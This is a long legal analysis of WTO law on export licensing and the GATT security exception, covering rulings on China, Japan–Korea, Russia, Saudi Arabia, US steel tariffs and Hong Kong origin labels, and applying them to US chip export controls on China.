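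These promises bind only China, so they do not help its complaint about chips. They also matter less to the mineral controls China has imposed since 2023, which use licences, not taxes. If a licence breaches Article XI:1, China could still try to defend it under GATT's exceptions, including the one for security.

China ended its rare earth quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May. It continued to require export licences, which the rulings had not forbidden.

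### When a licence becomes a restriction

The complainants in the raw materials case also challenged China's export licences. The panel accepted licensing as such, because a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that GATT permits. But China's rules let officials ask applicants for unspecified "other" documents. The panel found that this open-ended discretion left exporters uncertain and was therefore a restriction under Article XI:1.

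China appealed, arguing that the panel had faulted the rule for a restriction that was only theoretical. It pointed out that nobody had identified a case of officials using the rule to block an export, and it offered evidence that they always granted a licence to applicants who supplied the listed documents. China argued that a licensing rule should count as a restriction only if it actually limits exports, or would do so in defined circumstances.

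The Appellate Body did not decide the licensing question. It found that China had not received proper notice of the claims, because the complainants had listed 37 Chinese measures and a string of treaty provisions without making clear which measures allegedly broke which provisions. It therefore declared the panel's licensing findings "moot and of no legal effect". Jaffe relies on the panel's reasoning about licences in his analysis of the chip controls but does not mention in his discussion of Article XI that the Appellate Body set that reasoning aside.

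In another part of the appeal report, which interprets the exception for shortages, the Appellate Body defined a restriction as something with a limiting effect. Because the title of Article XI refers to "quantitative" restrictions, it concluded that the effect must be on the amount of a product traded. China's lawyers could have used this definition to defend their own paperwork rules. It is little help to the United States, because BIS introduced the chip controls to reduce the number of powerful processors that reach China.

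The best authority on discretionary licensing is still the 1999 ruling on India's import licences, which covered many agricultural, textile and industrial goods. The panel reasoned that such licensing limits trade "by [its] very nature" because officials might refuse some imports. It drew on the 1988 chip ruling, which had borrowed from a decision about imports. Panels have thus applied the same test to imports and exports, so the United States would probably fail if it argued that the Indian ruling applies only to imports.

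The finding on China's licences no longer counts, but the idea behind it survived an appeal in a later case about Argentina's import restrictions. According to *WTO Rules and Major Cases*, a guide from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor to MITI, Argentina introduced non-automatic licensing for about 400 imported items in 2008. It later required importers of nearly all goods to obtain advance approval, which agencies could withhold without clear criteria. A panel found that this system breached Article XI:1, and the Appellate Body agreed in January 2015.

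BIS's licensing is more orderly than Argentina's was. BIS publishes technical thresholds, lists of destinations and the policy under which it reviews each application. Clear rules would help the United States answer the complaint that officials have unlimited discretion, but they don't make licences automatic, and a published presumption of denial makes the restriction easier to prove.

### Japan's controls on materials for South Korea

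On 4 July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korean manufacturers bought mostly from Japanese suppliers. They were fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic film used in flexible screens; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns; and hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon. All three appear on international control lists. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, can be used to make the nerve agent sarin.

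Japan still allowed the exports, but its companies now had to apply for an individual licence for each contract, and a review could take about 90 days. Previously, they could ship the materials to South Korea under bulk licences, each covering many shipments over up to three years. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted countries, which made it harder to export many other controlled goods there.

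The two governments disagreed about why Japan had acted. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labourers before 1945. Japan considered such claims settled by a 1965 treaty. South Korea called the new controls retaliation for the ruling. Japanese officials mentioned a loss of trust between the governments, but said Japan had made the change because of weaknesses in South Korea's own export controls and problems with particular shipments.

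South Korea took the dispute (DS590) to the WTO in September 2019. It claimed that Japan had broken Article I by ending bulk licences for South Korea without imposing similar restrictions on other members. It also claimed that the new licensing procedures were themselves a restriction on exports under Article XI:1. Jaffe points out that this second claim makes sense only if Article XI:1 covers licences unrelated to quotas, since Japan had set no quotas.

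Japan answered that it had only changed how it administered licences. It said it had always required a licence for these materials and had offered bulk licences as a favour to countries it trusted. It also argued that the security exception would cover the change in any case. The United States supported Japan on that point, telling WTO members in July 2020 that only Japan could judge what its security required.

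Leaving security aside, South Korea had the better argument under Article XI:1. A review of several weeks is far longer than the five working days that GATT members accepted as automatic, and the 1988 panel had condemned delays of up to three months by the same Japanese ministry, which then had a different name. Japan's old bulk licences were also discretionary, so under the reasoning in the Indian case they were already restrictions, though milder ones. Japan's argument that licences were nothing new therefore does not help it much.

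The effects on trade differed greatly between the materials. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019, and their annual value fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. But Japan approved its first shipment of photoresists within about five weeks and eased the rules for them in December 2019. South Korea's chipmakers avoided serious production losses by drawing on stocks, buying from other foreign suppliers and using more domestic hydrogen fluoride.

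The figures for hydrogen fluoride do not isolate the effect of Japan's licensing, because some of the fall in trade came from South Korean buyers who no longer wanted to depend on Japan. Some of these buyers stayed away after licences became available. That would have complicated any calculation of retaliation, because Japanese exporters bore part of the cost.

South Korea suspended the case in November 2019 while the governments talked, then asked for a panel in June 2020. WTO members agreed to create one the following month, but nobody was ever appointed to it. In March 2023 South Korea's government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers. Japan agreed to restore the earlier treatment of the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its complaint that month.

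DS590 is the closest precedent for the chip dispute, because a technologically advanced country used security licences to restrict supplies to a neighbour's chip industry. But it shows only that one government was willing to challenge such controls under Article XI:1, and that the controls ended when the countries' political quarrel ended.

### Do security licences fall under Article XI:1?

Jaffe suggests that the United States could read Article XI:1 narrowly, as covering only licences that share out quotas. He bases this reading partly on the 1988 chip case, which he describes as being about licences that limited exports to the United States and worked like a quota. But the panel's findings concerned exports to countries other than the United States, and the faults it found were a minimum price and slow licensing. If anything, the case shows that a licence can breach Article XI:1 without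 a quota.

The article's wording also counts against him, because it lists licences separately from quotas and then adds "other measures". Even if "licences" meant only those that allocate quotas, a security licence would still be one of the "other measures". The 1988 panel called this wording comprehensive.

Jaffe's second piece of evidence comes from the rare earths case. China required exporters to have past export experience and a minimum amount of capital, and the complainants did not challenge these conditions under Article XI:1. He infers that they thought Article XI:1 did not cover limits unrelated to quotas. A simpler explanation is that they had an easier claim, since China had promised in its accession protocol to let companies trade freely. Two of the three complainants, the United States and the EU, had challenged China's licensing system under Article XI:1 in the raw materials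 case.

The United States has itself argued that discretionary licensing is a restriction, both in the case it brought against India and as one of the complainants against Argentina. Those arguments would not bind it in a new dispute, but a panel would notice that it had previously argued for the rule it was resisting.

The best point in Jaffe's favour is that there has been no ruling on a security licence. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* confirms that none of the earlier panels on export restrictions had to consider the security exception. Jaffe also cites a study by the economist Chad Bown suggesting that CoCom matters generally stayed out of GATT as long as countries respected the spirit of Article XXI. But if governments kept quiet because they expected that exception to protect them, their silence is weak evidence about Article XI. Even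 METI, the Japanese trade ministry whose controls were at issue in DS590, lists Article XXI in its guide among the exceptions to the ban on quantitative restrictions.

A more practical objection is that the broad reading covers too much. Nearly every advanced economy licenses exports of dual-use goods, and officials can nearly always refuse a license. If that discretion alone is enough to breach Article XI:1, all these systems, including those of countries that might complain, breach it and depend on an exception. Jaffe worries that this exposes every government to tedious litigation. But members already have to justify their restrictions on narcotics to the WTO, and controls on dual-use goods would be in the same position.

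The broad reading is clearly stronger, because it fits both the text and the rulings. A panel would very probably find that BIS's licence requirement for chips shipped from the United States to China breaches Article XI:1, and the American defence would then depend on Article XXI.

Jaffe's narrower reading of Article XI:1 would not help the United States after January 2026, when BIS capped shipments of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. The cap limits quantity and is enforced through export licences, so the article would cover it even on that reading.

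## Russia's transit ban and Saudi Arabia's tolerance of piracy

If a panel finds that the chip controls breach Article XI:1, it must then decide how much of the American security defence it may review. Governments had disagreed about this since 1949, and no tribunal resolved it until two WTO panels did in 2019 and 2020. The first case concerned Russia's limits on Ukrainian freight, and the second concerned Saudi Arabia's tolerance of pirated sports broadcasts. Both panels decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, but they gave the defending government wide freedom to choose its response.

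### Russia's transit restrictions

After a change of government in February 2014, Ukraine signed an association agreement with the European Union and stayed out of the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union led by Russia. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia. In August 2014 Russia banned many food imports from those countries.

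From 1 January 2016, Russia closed its border with Ukraine to lorries and trains travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. They had to detour through Belarus and carry identification seals and registration cards. In July Russia extended this rule to freight for the Kyrgyz Republic. It also banned the transit of foods on its prohibited list and of any goods subject to import duty in the Eurasian Economic Union. The Kazakh and Kyrgyz governments could request exemptions, but Ukraine said Russia had never granted one.

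Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016, mainly under GATT Article V, which protects freedom of transit. The panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), was the first WTO ruling on the security exception.

### Who decides?

Russia barely defended the restrictions under Article V. It invoked the emergency clause and argued that this ended the panel's jurisdiction, because only a state can decide whether an emergency exists and what its security requires. In Russia's view, the panel could only record that Russia had cited the clause.

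Russia was also reluctant to describe the emergency. It posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest near their shared border, loses control of that border and imposes sanctions, while refugees cross over. When the panel asked how closely this matched the real situation, Russia's representative said some information was secret, then pointed to a passage about the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine in one of Ukraine's own WTO reports.

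The United States, a third party, also opposed any review. It first wrote that the panel lacked authority to examine the defence. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, since WTO members had created it to hear Ukraine's complaint. But it called the dispute "non-justiciable", or unsuitable for a tribunal to decide, arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers essential to its security. This argument would have led to much the same result as the first, because the panel could not have made any findings.

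Ukraine treated Article XXI as an ordinary defence that Russia had to prove. It argued that if a defending government only had to invoke the article, that government would decide its own case. Ukraine accepted that each country may choose how much protection it wants, but asked the panel to check whether Russia could reasonably have thought these measures necessary.

The EU argued that "which it considers" applies only to the word "necessary", so a panel could fully review whether an emergency existed. In its view, a panel could also check whether the stated interest was plausibly essential and whether the measure could protect it. The EU also wanted panels to ask whether a government had properly considered the interests of other affected countries.

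China agreed that the panel had jurisdiction but urged "extreme caution", and said members had "sole discretion" over their own security interests. US lawyers could quote this if China challenged the chip controls before a panel, but it would be of limited help because China also argued that governments must invoke the exception in good faith.

Canada and Singapore, like Russia and the United States, wanted broad deference. They accepted the panel's jurisdiction but thought that a government invoking an emergency should largely judge for itself whether one existed.

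### Why the panel reviewed the emergency itself

International tribunals can decide the extent of their own jurisdiction, and the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for Article XXI. The panel therefore found that Russia's defence was part of the case it had to decide. Russia's objection then depended on what the words "which it considers" in that article cover.

The panel first rejected the broad reading, under which the phrase also covers the three settings. It conceded that the grammar allows this reading, but reasoned that the settings could hardly limit a government's discretion if that government decided whether they applied.

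The panel also asked whether a tribunal could objectively determine the circumstances described in the clauses. It interpreted "relating to", in the clauses on nuclear materials and military supply, as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means", a standard from Appellate Body rulings on conservation. "In time of" requires a government to act during the war or emergency, which a panel can check from the dates. The panel reasoned that because the existence of a war is a question of fact, so is the existence of an emergency, which the clause lists alongside war.

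That last step is the least secure, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether they amount to an emergency. The panel reduced this difficulty by defining an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. The situation must also give rise to defence, military or public order interests, as the other situations listed in paragraph (b) do. Political and economic disputes do not qualify on their own, however serious.

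That distinction may be hard to apply to technology. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), an article on the ruling, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". A government that sees its lead in chips this way can describe the same policy as either economic or military.

The panel also considered the purpose of the WTO agreements, which is partly to make trade more secure and predictable. A country's obligations would offer little security if it could escape them by declaring that it wished to. The panel reviewed governments' discussions of Article XXI since 1949 and found no common understanding of it. It observed that governments had mostly invoked the emergency clause during armed conflicts and acute crises, but gave this pattern no legal weight.

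### The drafting history

The panel used the drafting history to confirm its reading. Article XXI came from the draft charter of the International Trade Organization, a body that governments planned in the 1940s but never created. The February 1947 draft listed the security exceptions with those for public morals and health, and did not include the words "which it considers". In May the United States proposed moving the security exceptions to a separate article that would apply to the whole charter.

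Clair Wilcox's 1946 argument with military officials continued within the US delegation in Geneva. The panel, drawing on archival research by the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde, described a delegation meeting on 4 July 1947 at which the War Department's representative wanted each country to have the power to interpret the exception for itself. The delegates also considered letting a country take any action that it considered "to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let that country judge both whether the action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects.

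Opponents feared that other countries would abuse such freedom, and one said it would be better to abandon the charter. The opponents won the vote, and the American proposal of that date let governments judge whether their action was necessary, but not whether it fell within the listed subjects.

The exception also came up at a meeting of the negotiating countries on 24 July. The Dutch delegate worried that, because some peace treaties were still unsigned, a country could claim that it was in an emergency and had to grow as much of its own food as possible. The US delegate agreed that too broad an exception "would permit anything under the sun". The aim was to allow real security measures without letting countries use security as a cover for commercial ones.

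The US delegate's example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already tightly controlled exports and imports. This helps the American case on chips a little, because it shows the drafters expected countries at peace to use the clause for export controls. But in that example, a world war had already been going on for two years.

Australia asked whether countries could still bring complaints about security measures. The US delegate said they could, and Australia dropped its concerns. The delegate added that nobody could accuse a country of violating the charter by acting under the exception, although a country harmed by the action could seek redress. This remark concerned actions that satisfied the exception and did not establish who decides whether an action does, though supporters of self-judgment can still cite it.

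The minutes of 4 July are the most damaging evidence against the current US position, but other governments had not seen them when they agreed to the text. The discussion on 24 July deserves more weight because the negotiating countries took part in it. It supports the panel's views on the danger of abuse and the right to complain, but is less clear about exactly what a panel may review.

### Good faith and plausibility

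The panel defined essential security interests as those related to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home. Since threats vary between countries and over time, it generally left each government to define its own interests. But governments must use the exception in good faith, so they cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one.

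A government must also state its interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The panel required more detail the further an emergency is from war or a breakdown of public order. Fighting near a border makes the interests at stake fairly obvious. In a less typical emergency, they are harder to infer from events, so a panel depends more on the government's explanation to tell a security measure from a commercial one.

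Russia never stated its interests explicitly. But the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and Russia had referred to the security of its border. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory".

Good faith also requires a plausible connection between the measure and the security interests it is meant to protect. The panel asked whether the transit restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine called the 2016 restrictions retaliation for its trade deal with the EU. The timing supported this, since the first restrictions began on the day the deal's trade provisions took effect.

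The panel accepted that the deal had prompted these restrictions. But it found that Ukraine's decision to integrate with the EU was connected to the events that had led to the emergency, so the restrictions were plausible as security measures. It let Russia alone decide whether they were necessary and did not ask whether milder measures would have worked.

This lenient standard would help the United States. Russia won even though Ukraine had good evidence of a trade motive, so China could not defeat the American defence merely by showing that BIS also wanted to preserve US technological leadership. The United States would have more trouble showing that an emergency exists, or that the controls meet the military supply clause.

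The panel considered the security exception before deciding whether Russia had breached GATT. It reasoned that an emergency changes the circumstances so fundamentally that the panel did not first have to decide whether the measures would be lawful in normal times. In case of an appeal, it added that they would otherwise probably have breached Article V. The panel rejected Russia's argument about jurisdiction but ruled in its favor. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

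### The case for full self-judgment

The United States criticised the ruling when members adopted it, according to minutes reprinted in a course reader from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). The United States said the panel had failed to interpret Article XXI as a whole and had dismissed the self-judging reading in two sentences. Supporters of that reading can also point out that Article XX, GATT's list of general exceptions, has no wording like "which it considers necessary".

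The panel's reading still gives these words a substantial effect. Russia alone judged whether its measures were necessary, whereas a government relying on the health exception in Article XX has to prove necessity to a panel. One objection to the United States' reading is that it makes the list of settings pointless. The United States could reply that honest governments would follow the list even if no tribunal enforced it. But the drafters worried about governments that would abuse the exception, and those are the least likely to follow guidance.

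The United States also relied on past practice, saying that it had held this view for over 70 years and that every member whose security measures had drawn a complaint had held it too, including the EU and Canada. But these positions came mostly from governments defending their own measures, and Argentina took the opposite view in 1982, when it was the target of restrictions.

The best argument for self-judgment is that trade panels have no expertise in military threats, and governments may be unable to show them the intelligence behind a decision. Russia also warned that hearing such disputes could endanger the trading system. Panels' limited expertise and evidence are a good reason not to let them decide whether a chip ban is necessary, but a weaker reason to stop them from deciding whether two countries are in an armed conflict or a serious crisis, which usually depends on public events.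 The panel noted that the International Court of Justice answers legal questions even when they have political aspects.

The EU told the same meeting that governments need some discretion over security but unlimited discretion would invite abuse. The panel's compromise is more convincing than either extreme because it leaves the military judgement to governments while preserving the limits in the text. The United States has not accepted the compromise and has since sought to rule out such review.

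A stronger American criticism is that the panel made Russia's case for it. Russia had offered little beyond hints, and the panel filled the gaps partly with UN resolutions that Ukraine had submitted. The United States argued that once the panel had claimed the power to review the defence, it should have gone no further, because Russia had not substantiated one. But under that rule Russia would presumably have lost, and the United States could also lose if it refused on principle to explain its chip controls to a panel.

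### Piracy during the Gulf rupture

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar and closed its land, sea and air borders to the country. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and extremism, which Qatar denied. Bahrain, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates took similar steps.

The rupture left beIN, a Doha-based broadcaster with rights to major sports competitions across the region, unable to protect those rights in Saudi Arabia. In August a pirate service called beoutQ began rebroadcasting beIN's channels. Saudi law firms would not act for beIN because the government had taken measures against anyone who showed sympathy for Qatar. Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ.

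Qatar complained in October 2018 under TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Saudi Arabia refused to hold consultations or deal with Qatar in any way, so the panel had the WTO's staff pass documents between the two governments. The panel's report, *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights*, came out in 2020.

The panel returned to the usual order and looked for breaches before considering the security exception. This suited the dispute because Saudi Arabia did not address Qatar's factual evidence, and the panel had to establish what the government had done. It found that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from obtaining lawyers to enforce its rights in civil proceedings, contrary to TRIPS Articles 41.1 and 42. It also found enough evidence that people or companies under Saudi jurisdiction operated beoutQ. Saudi Arabia had breached Article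 61 by failing to apply criminal procedures to them, according to the IRIS Legal Observations summary *WTO: Panel Report on Sports Piracy in Saudi Arabia*.

Saudi Arabia defended itself under Article 73(b)(iii) of TRIPS, which has the same wording as GATT's emergency clause. Saudi Arabia and Qatar both accepted the interpretation from the Russian case, as did most of the third parties that commented, including Russia. The United States and Bahrain argued that the clause was self-judging. The panel turned the earlier reasoning into four questions: whether an emergency existed, whether Saudi Arabia had acted during it, whether it had stated its security interests clearly enough, and whether its actions were plausibly linked to those interests.

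Qatar argued that Saudi Arabia could not create an emergency by cutting ties and then cite the emergency to justify cutting them. Japan also called Saudi Arabia's reasoning circular. The panel relied on a combination of facts, including the complete break in relations, the similar steps by other countries and the accusations of terrorism. It did not decide whether the accusations were true.

This only partly answers the objection, because much of the evidence was Saudi Arabia's and its allies' own actions and allegations. A government can apparently help create the emergency it later relies on. But few governments would cut every tie with a neighbour just to win a trade case. It is harder to say whether a rivalry between countries that still trade and talk can qualify as an emergency. Later panels faced that question in disputes over US metal tariffs and Hong Kong origin labels.

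The panel found that both the obstruction of beIN's lawyers and the failure to prosecute took place during the emergency. Saudi Arabia described its interest as protection "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar objected that this was too vague for a dispute so far from war, but the panel accepted it. The panel explained that the requirement to state an interest is "not a particularly onerous one", since the statement mainly gives a panel something to compare the measures with. In practice, panels may therefore ask for only a little more detail when an emergency is less typical.

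The panel reached different conclusions on the two measures at the final step of its analysis. It accepted Saudi Arabia's measure preventing Saudi lawyers from representing a Qatari company, because this was plausibly part of the country's policy of ending all contact between Saudis and Qataris.

The panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ and the security interests it had stated, so the security exception did not cover that failure. Saudi authorities could have enforced their own criminal law against the pirates without any Saudi dealing with beIN or another Qatari. The piracy also harmed sports bodies and broadcasters from countries not involved in the quarrel. Brazil had told the panel that it could not see how allowing a copyright pirate to operate protected anyone's essential security. The panel recommended that Saudi Arabia bring its conduct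 into line with TRIPS.

The plausibility test is therefore lenient, but a government can still fail it. The panel applied it to each measure separately, so a genuine emergency did not excuse everything Saudi Arabia did during it. The United States might likewise successfully defend one part of the chip controls and fail to defend another.

The ruling has less formal authority than the one on Russia. Saudi Arabia appealed to the paralysed Appellate Body on 28 July 2020, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020), so members could not adopt the report. Saudi Arabia and Qatar ended the dispute in 2022 after restoring relations. Later panels can still draw on the report's reasoning.

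### The resulting test

Together, the two reports provide a test for any measure that a government defends under the security exception. Both panels applied the exception's emergency clause, so the test's steps for nuclear materials and military supply rest on the general reasoning of the panel in the Russia case.

1. **Breach.** The complaining country must show that the measure breaks a WTO obligation. The panel in the Russian case postponed this step, but the Saudi panel put it first.
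2. **Setting.** The panel decides objectively whether the measure falls within one of the listed settings. For nuclear materials or military supply, the measure must have a close and genuine relationship to the materials or traffic described. For the emergency clause, there must be a war or a crisis that raises defence, military or public order interests, and the government must have acted during it.
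3. **Stated interest.** The government must identify the essential security interest it is protecting clearly enough for the panel to compare it with the measure. It must give more detail if the emergency is far from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order.
4. **Good faith.** The government generally chooses which security interests are essential, but it may not relabel a trade interest as one of them.
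5. **Plausibility.** The measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency or the stated interest that the government could not plausibly have adopted it as protection. The panel checks each measure separately.
6. **Necessity.** If the measure passes the earlier steps, the government alone decides whether it is necessary. The panel does not ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

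## US metal tariffs and the Hong Kong origin label

The United States lost five WTO cases in December 2022 after invoking the security exception. Four concerned its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the fifth its rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the label "China". Unlike the panels in the Russian and Saudi cases, these panels found no emergency in international relations, so they never reached the lenient plausibility test that Russia's transit ban had passed. Their reports are the fullest account so far of how bad relations must be before the emergency clause applies.

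### The 2018 tariffs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a US president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. Commerce began investigating steel and aluminium in April 2017. It concluded that imports and worldwide excess capacity were weakening American producers, according to a summary by Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. In March 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. He exempted some suppliers, and in August he doubled the duty on Turkish steel to 50% during a dispute over Turkey's detention of an American pastor. In 2020 he extended the duties to products made from the metals, such as nails and cables.

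The same three panellists ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and wrote nearly identical reports. In China's case, *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022), they found that the duties exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised under GATT Article II. They also found that the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea breached the most-favoured-nation rule.

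China also argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, which are temporary limits that a country may use, under strict conditions, to protect an industry from a surge of imports. The panel disagreed because the United States had acted under Article XXI, so invoking it had a legal effect even though the defence failed. China had already put tariffs on American goods in response to what it considered a safeguard. Another panel ruled against those tariffs in August 2023, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

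### Overcapacity as an emergency

At first the United States named no emergency. In a statement to WTO members, the United States (2018) argued that a panel could make no finding "other than to note that the United States has invoked Article XXI". *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) reports that the United States softened this position during the proceedings, which included hearings in October 2019 and January 2021. It still denied that a panel could review its defence, but added that the public information about the tariffs related "most naturally" to the emergency clause.

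In *Determining an emergency in international relations when invoking the security exception*, Dinh (2026) takes this fallback argument as an acknowledgement that a panel may assess an emergency objectively. That seems to read too much into the argument, since lawyers often argue in the alternative without giving up their main point.

The United States cited overcapacity as the emergency. Steelmakers, above all in China, could produce far more than the world wanted to buy, and their surplus pushed down prices and threatened American mills, which the United States argued it needed for its security. To show that other governments were also alarmed, it submitted statements from a 2018 meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from that year's G7 summit.

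The panel was not persuaded that overcapacity had affected international relations in the way the emergency clause requires. The American exhibits were poor evidence of an emergency between governments because they showed governments working together on the problem. The chair of the OECD meeting had called excess capacity a serious concern and reported an agreement "to enhance cooperation in the WTO". The G7 leaders had urged members of an international forum on steel to carry out its recommendations.

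The choice of targets also hurt the American case. *Security Exceptions Redux*, a blog post on the rulings, points out that the United States imposed the tariffs on allies to deal with a surplus that came from China. At most, the United States could show a domestic emergency.

The military supply clause would hardly have been easier to use, because James Mattis, then defence secretary, had told the Commerce Department that the military needed only about 3% of American steel and aluminium production.

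*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) asks whether the result would have changed if the United States had instead argued that it needed steel because of tensions with China or the war in Ukraine. Its author doubts that it would have. Even on timing alone, the Ukraine argument would have had a problem, because the tariffs came four years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

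### A label for Hong Kong

Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in 1997 but is a separate member of the WTO because it runs its own customs and trade policy. US customs continued to accept "Hong Kong" as an origin label. On 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests, China imposed a national security law on the territory. Two weeks later President Trump declared that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds* that the US required Hong Kong goods to carry the label "China" from 9 November 2020.

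The exports concerned made up only 0.1% of Hong Kong's total, according to remarks by its commerce secretary cited in Chaisse and Olaoye's (2023) case note, *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*. He said Hong Kong sued mainly to defend its status as a separate customs territory.

The panel report *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022) found that the United States had breached GATT Article IX:1, which applies the most-favoured-nation principle to origin labels. American customs officers still treated the goods as products of Hong Kong when they charged duties, but required the labels to name another WTO member. The United States therefore needed the security exception to justify the requirement.

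### The grammar of "which it considers"

The American lawyers argued from the grammar of Article XXI(b) that the exception is self-judging. Its list of circumstances follows the words "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The clauses on nuclear materials and military supply begin with "relating to", and the emergency clause begins with "taken in time of".

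The United States reads "which it considers" as opening a single relative clause that runs to the end of each item on the list. On this reading, "relating to" describes the nearest noun, "interests", as such phrases normally do in English. The government therefore judges for itself whether its interests relate to arms traffic and whether it is acting in time of an emergency.

The word "taken" is a problem for this reading. It has to describe "action", because governments take actions, not interests. The United States accepted this in the Hong Kong case and also in the steel case, in the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*. But "action" comes before "which it considers". The Hong Kong panel concluded that the emergency clause attaches to a word outside the relative clause, so the relative clause cannot be the single unit that the United States described.

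The panel also thought that the verb "considers" applies only to "necessary". To get the American meaning, the drafters would have had to refer to action which a member considers necessary *and considers to be* taken in time of war. The panel instead read the sentence as setting two conditions on the "action". The government must consider the action necessary, and the action must in fact fall within one of the settings.

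The French and Spanish texts have equal authority with the English, and they weakened the US position. The French version has a colon before the list, which marks a break. In Spanish, the word for "relating", *relativas*, is feminine plural, so it agrees with *medidas* (measures) and cannot agree with *intereses* (interests), which is masculine. The United States suggested that parts of the Spanish text might be translation errors. The panel replied that members had had several chances to correct the text but had not done so.

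The Hong Kong panel went further than the panel in the Russia case, which had conceded that the grammar allowed the broad reading. It did not need the argument that this reading makes the list pointless, but it added an argument from paragraph (a), which lets members withhold sensitive information. If invoking paragraph (b) ended all inquiry, a panel would never ask for such information, and a member would not need a right to refuse it.

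The English part of this analysis is less conclusive than the panel suggested, because people write loose sentences and the panel itself accepted that "relating to" could describe "interests". The Spanish text is much clearer, but it became authentic only with the WTO agreements of 1994, so it is not evidence of what the drafters meant in 1947. It is still part of the treaty that binds WTO members today, and the US delegation's minutes from July 1947 support the same reading.

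### How grave is an emergency?

The United States defined an emergency broadly, as any situation of danger or conflict in political or economic contact between nations that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent attention. It added that whether a situation is that serious is "inherently subjective".

The panel started from a similar dictionary entry and then turned again to the French and Spanish texts, which have "grave international tension" where the English has "emergency". A French dictionary defines *tension* as the state of something that threatens to break. The clause also gives war as an example of an emergency. The panel concluded that an emergency is a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", amounting to "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations.

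The panel described a scale running from friendly relations to breakdown. Most political tensions, even quite serious ones, do not come close enough to breakdown to count as an emergency in international relations. The government's own view is relevant, but a panel can check it against outward signs.

The steel panel set a similar standard. *Security Exceptions Redux* quotes the panel as requiring a situation "equally grave or severe" to war in its effect on international relations.

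The Hong Kong panel defined an emergency more broadly than the panel in the Russian case in two ways. The earlier panel had tied emergencies to defence, military or public order interests. The Hong Kong panel expected emergencies to involve such interests normally but did not require it. It also accepted that an emergency can arise outside the country that invokes it, since a war between two states may damage the relations of many others. It cited the American delegate's 1947 example of the controls the United States imposed before it entered the Second World War.

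The panel looked only at how far relations had deteriorated, not at who was to blame or whether the accusations were true. This spares panels from judging China's conduct in Hong Kong, which they are badly placed to do. It also means that terrible events inside a country do not count unless other governments react strongly enough to them.

### The evidence on Hong Kong

The United States submitted its own laws and reports, statements by its officials and by other governments, and press articles. Much of it described repression. The State Department reported in March 2021 that there had been at least 99 arrests of opposition politicians, activists and protesters under the security law, and said the authorities had postponed legislative elections by at least a year. In a statement in February 2022, a group of 21 governments expressed "deep concern" about attacks on press freedom.

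Other evidence concerned how governments had responded. The United States had ended its extradition arrangements with Hong Kong, stopped training the city's police, tightened export controls and authorised sanctions on individuals. Canada had also suspended extradition. The EU had restricted exports of some sensitive equipment, and it told the panel that there were "significant elements" pointing to an emergency. The EU had argued for objective review, the kind of test the panel used, and still thought the United States might pass it.

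The panel acknowledged that the events had affected international relations but found that they fell short of a near-breakdown. Some of the strongest evidence against the United States came from its own documents:

- The State Department report listed agreements with Hong Kong on taxation, parcel delivery and air services that were still in force.
- It also noted that Hong Kong took part, separately from China, in 24 international organisations and other multilateral bodies.
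- The Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which Congress passed in 2020, excluded sanctions on imports of goods and stated that it did not authorise military force against China.
- Customs guidance confirmed that the new label did not change the duties on Hong Kong's goods.

Trade had continued largely as before, apart from the origin label and some export controls. The panel saw no evidence that any government had cut diplomatic, consular or economic ties with Hong Kong or China, or had taken measures against mainland China over these events. It contrasted the situation with the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine and with Saudi Arabia's complete break with Qatar.

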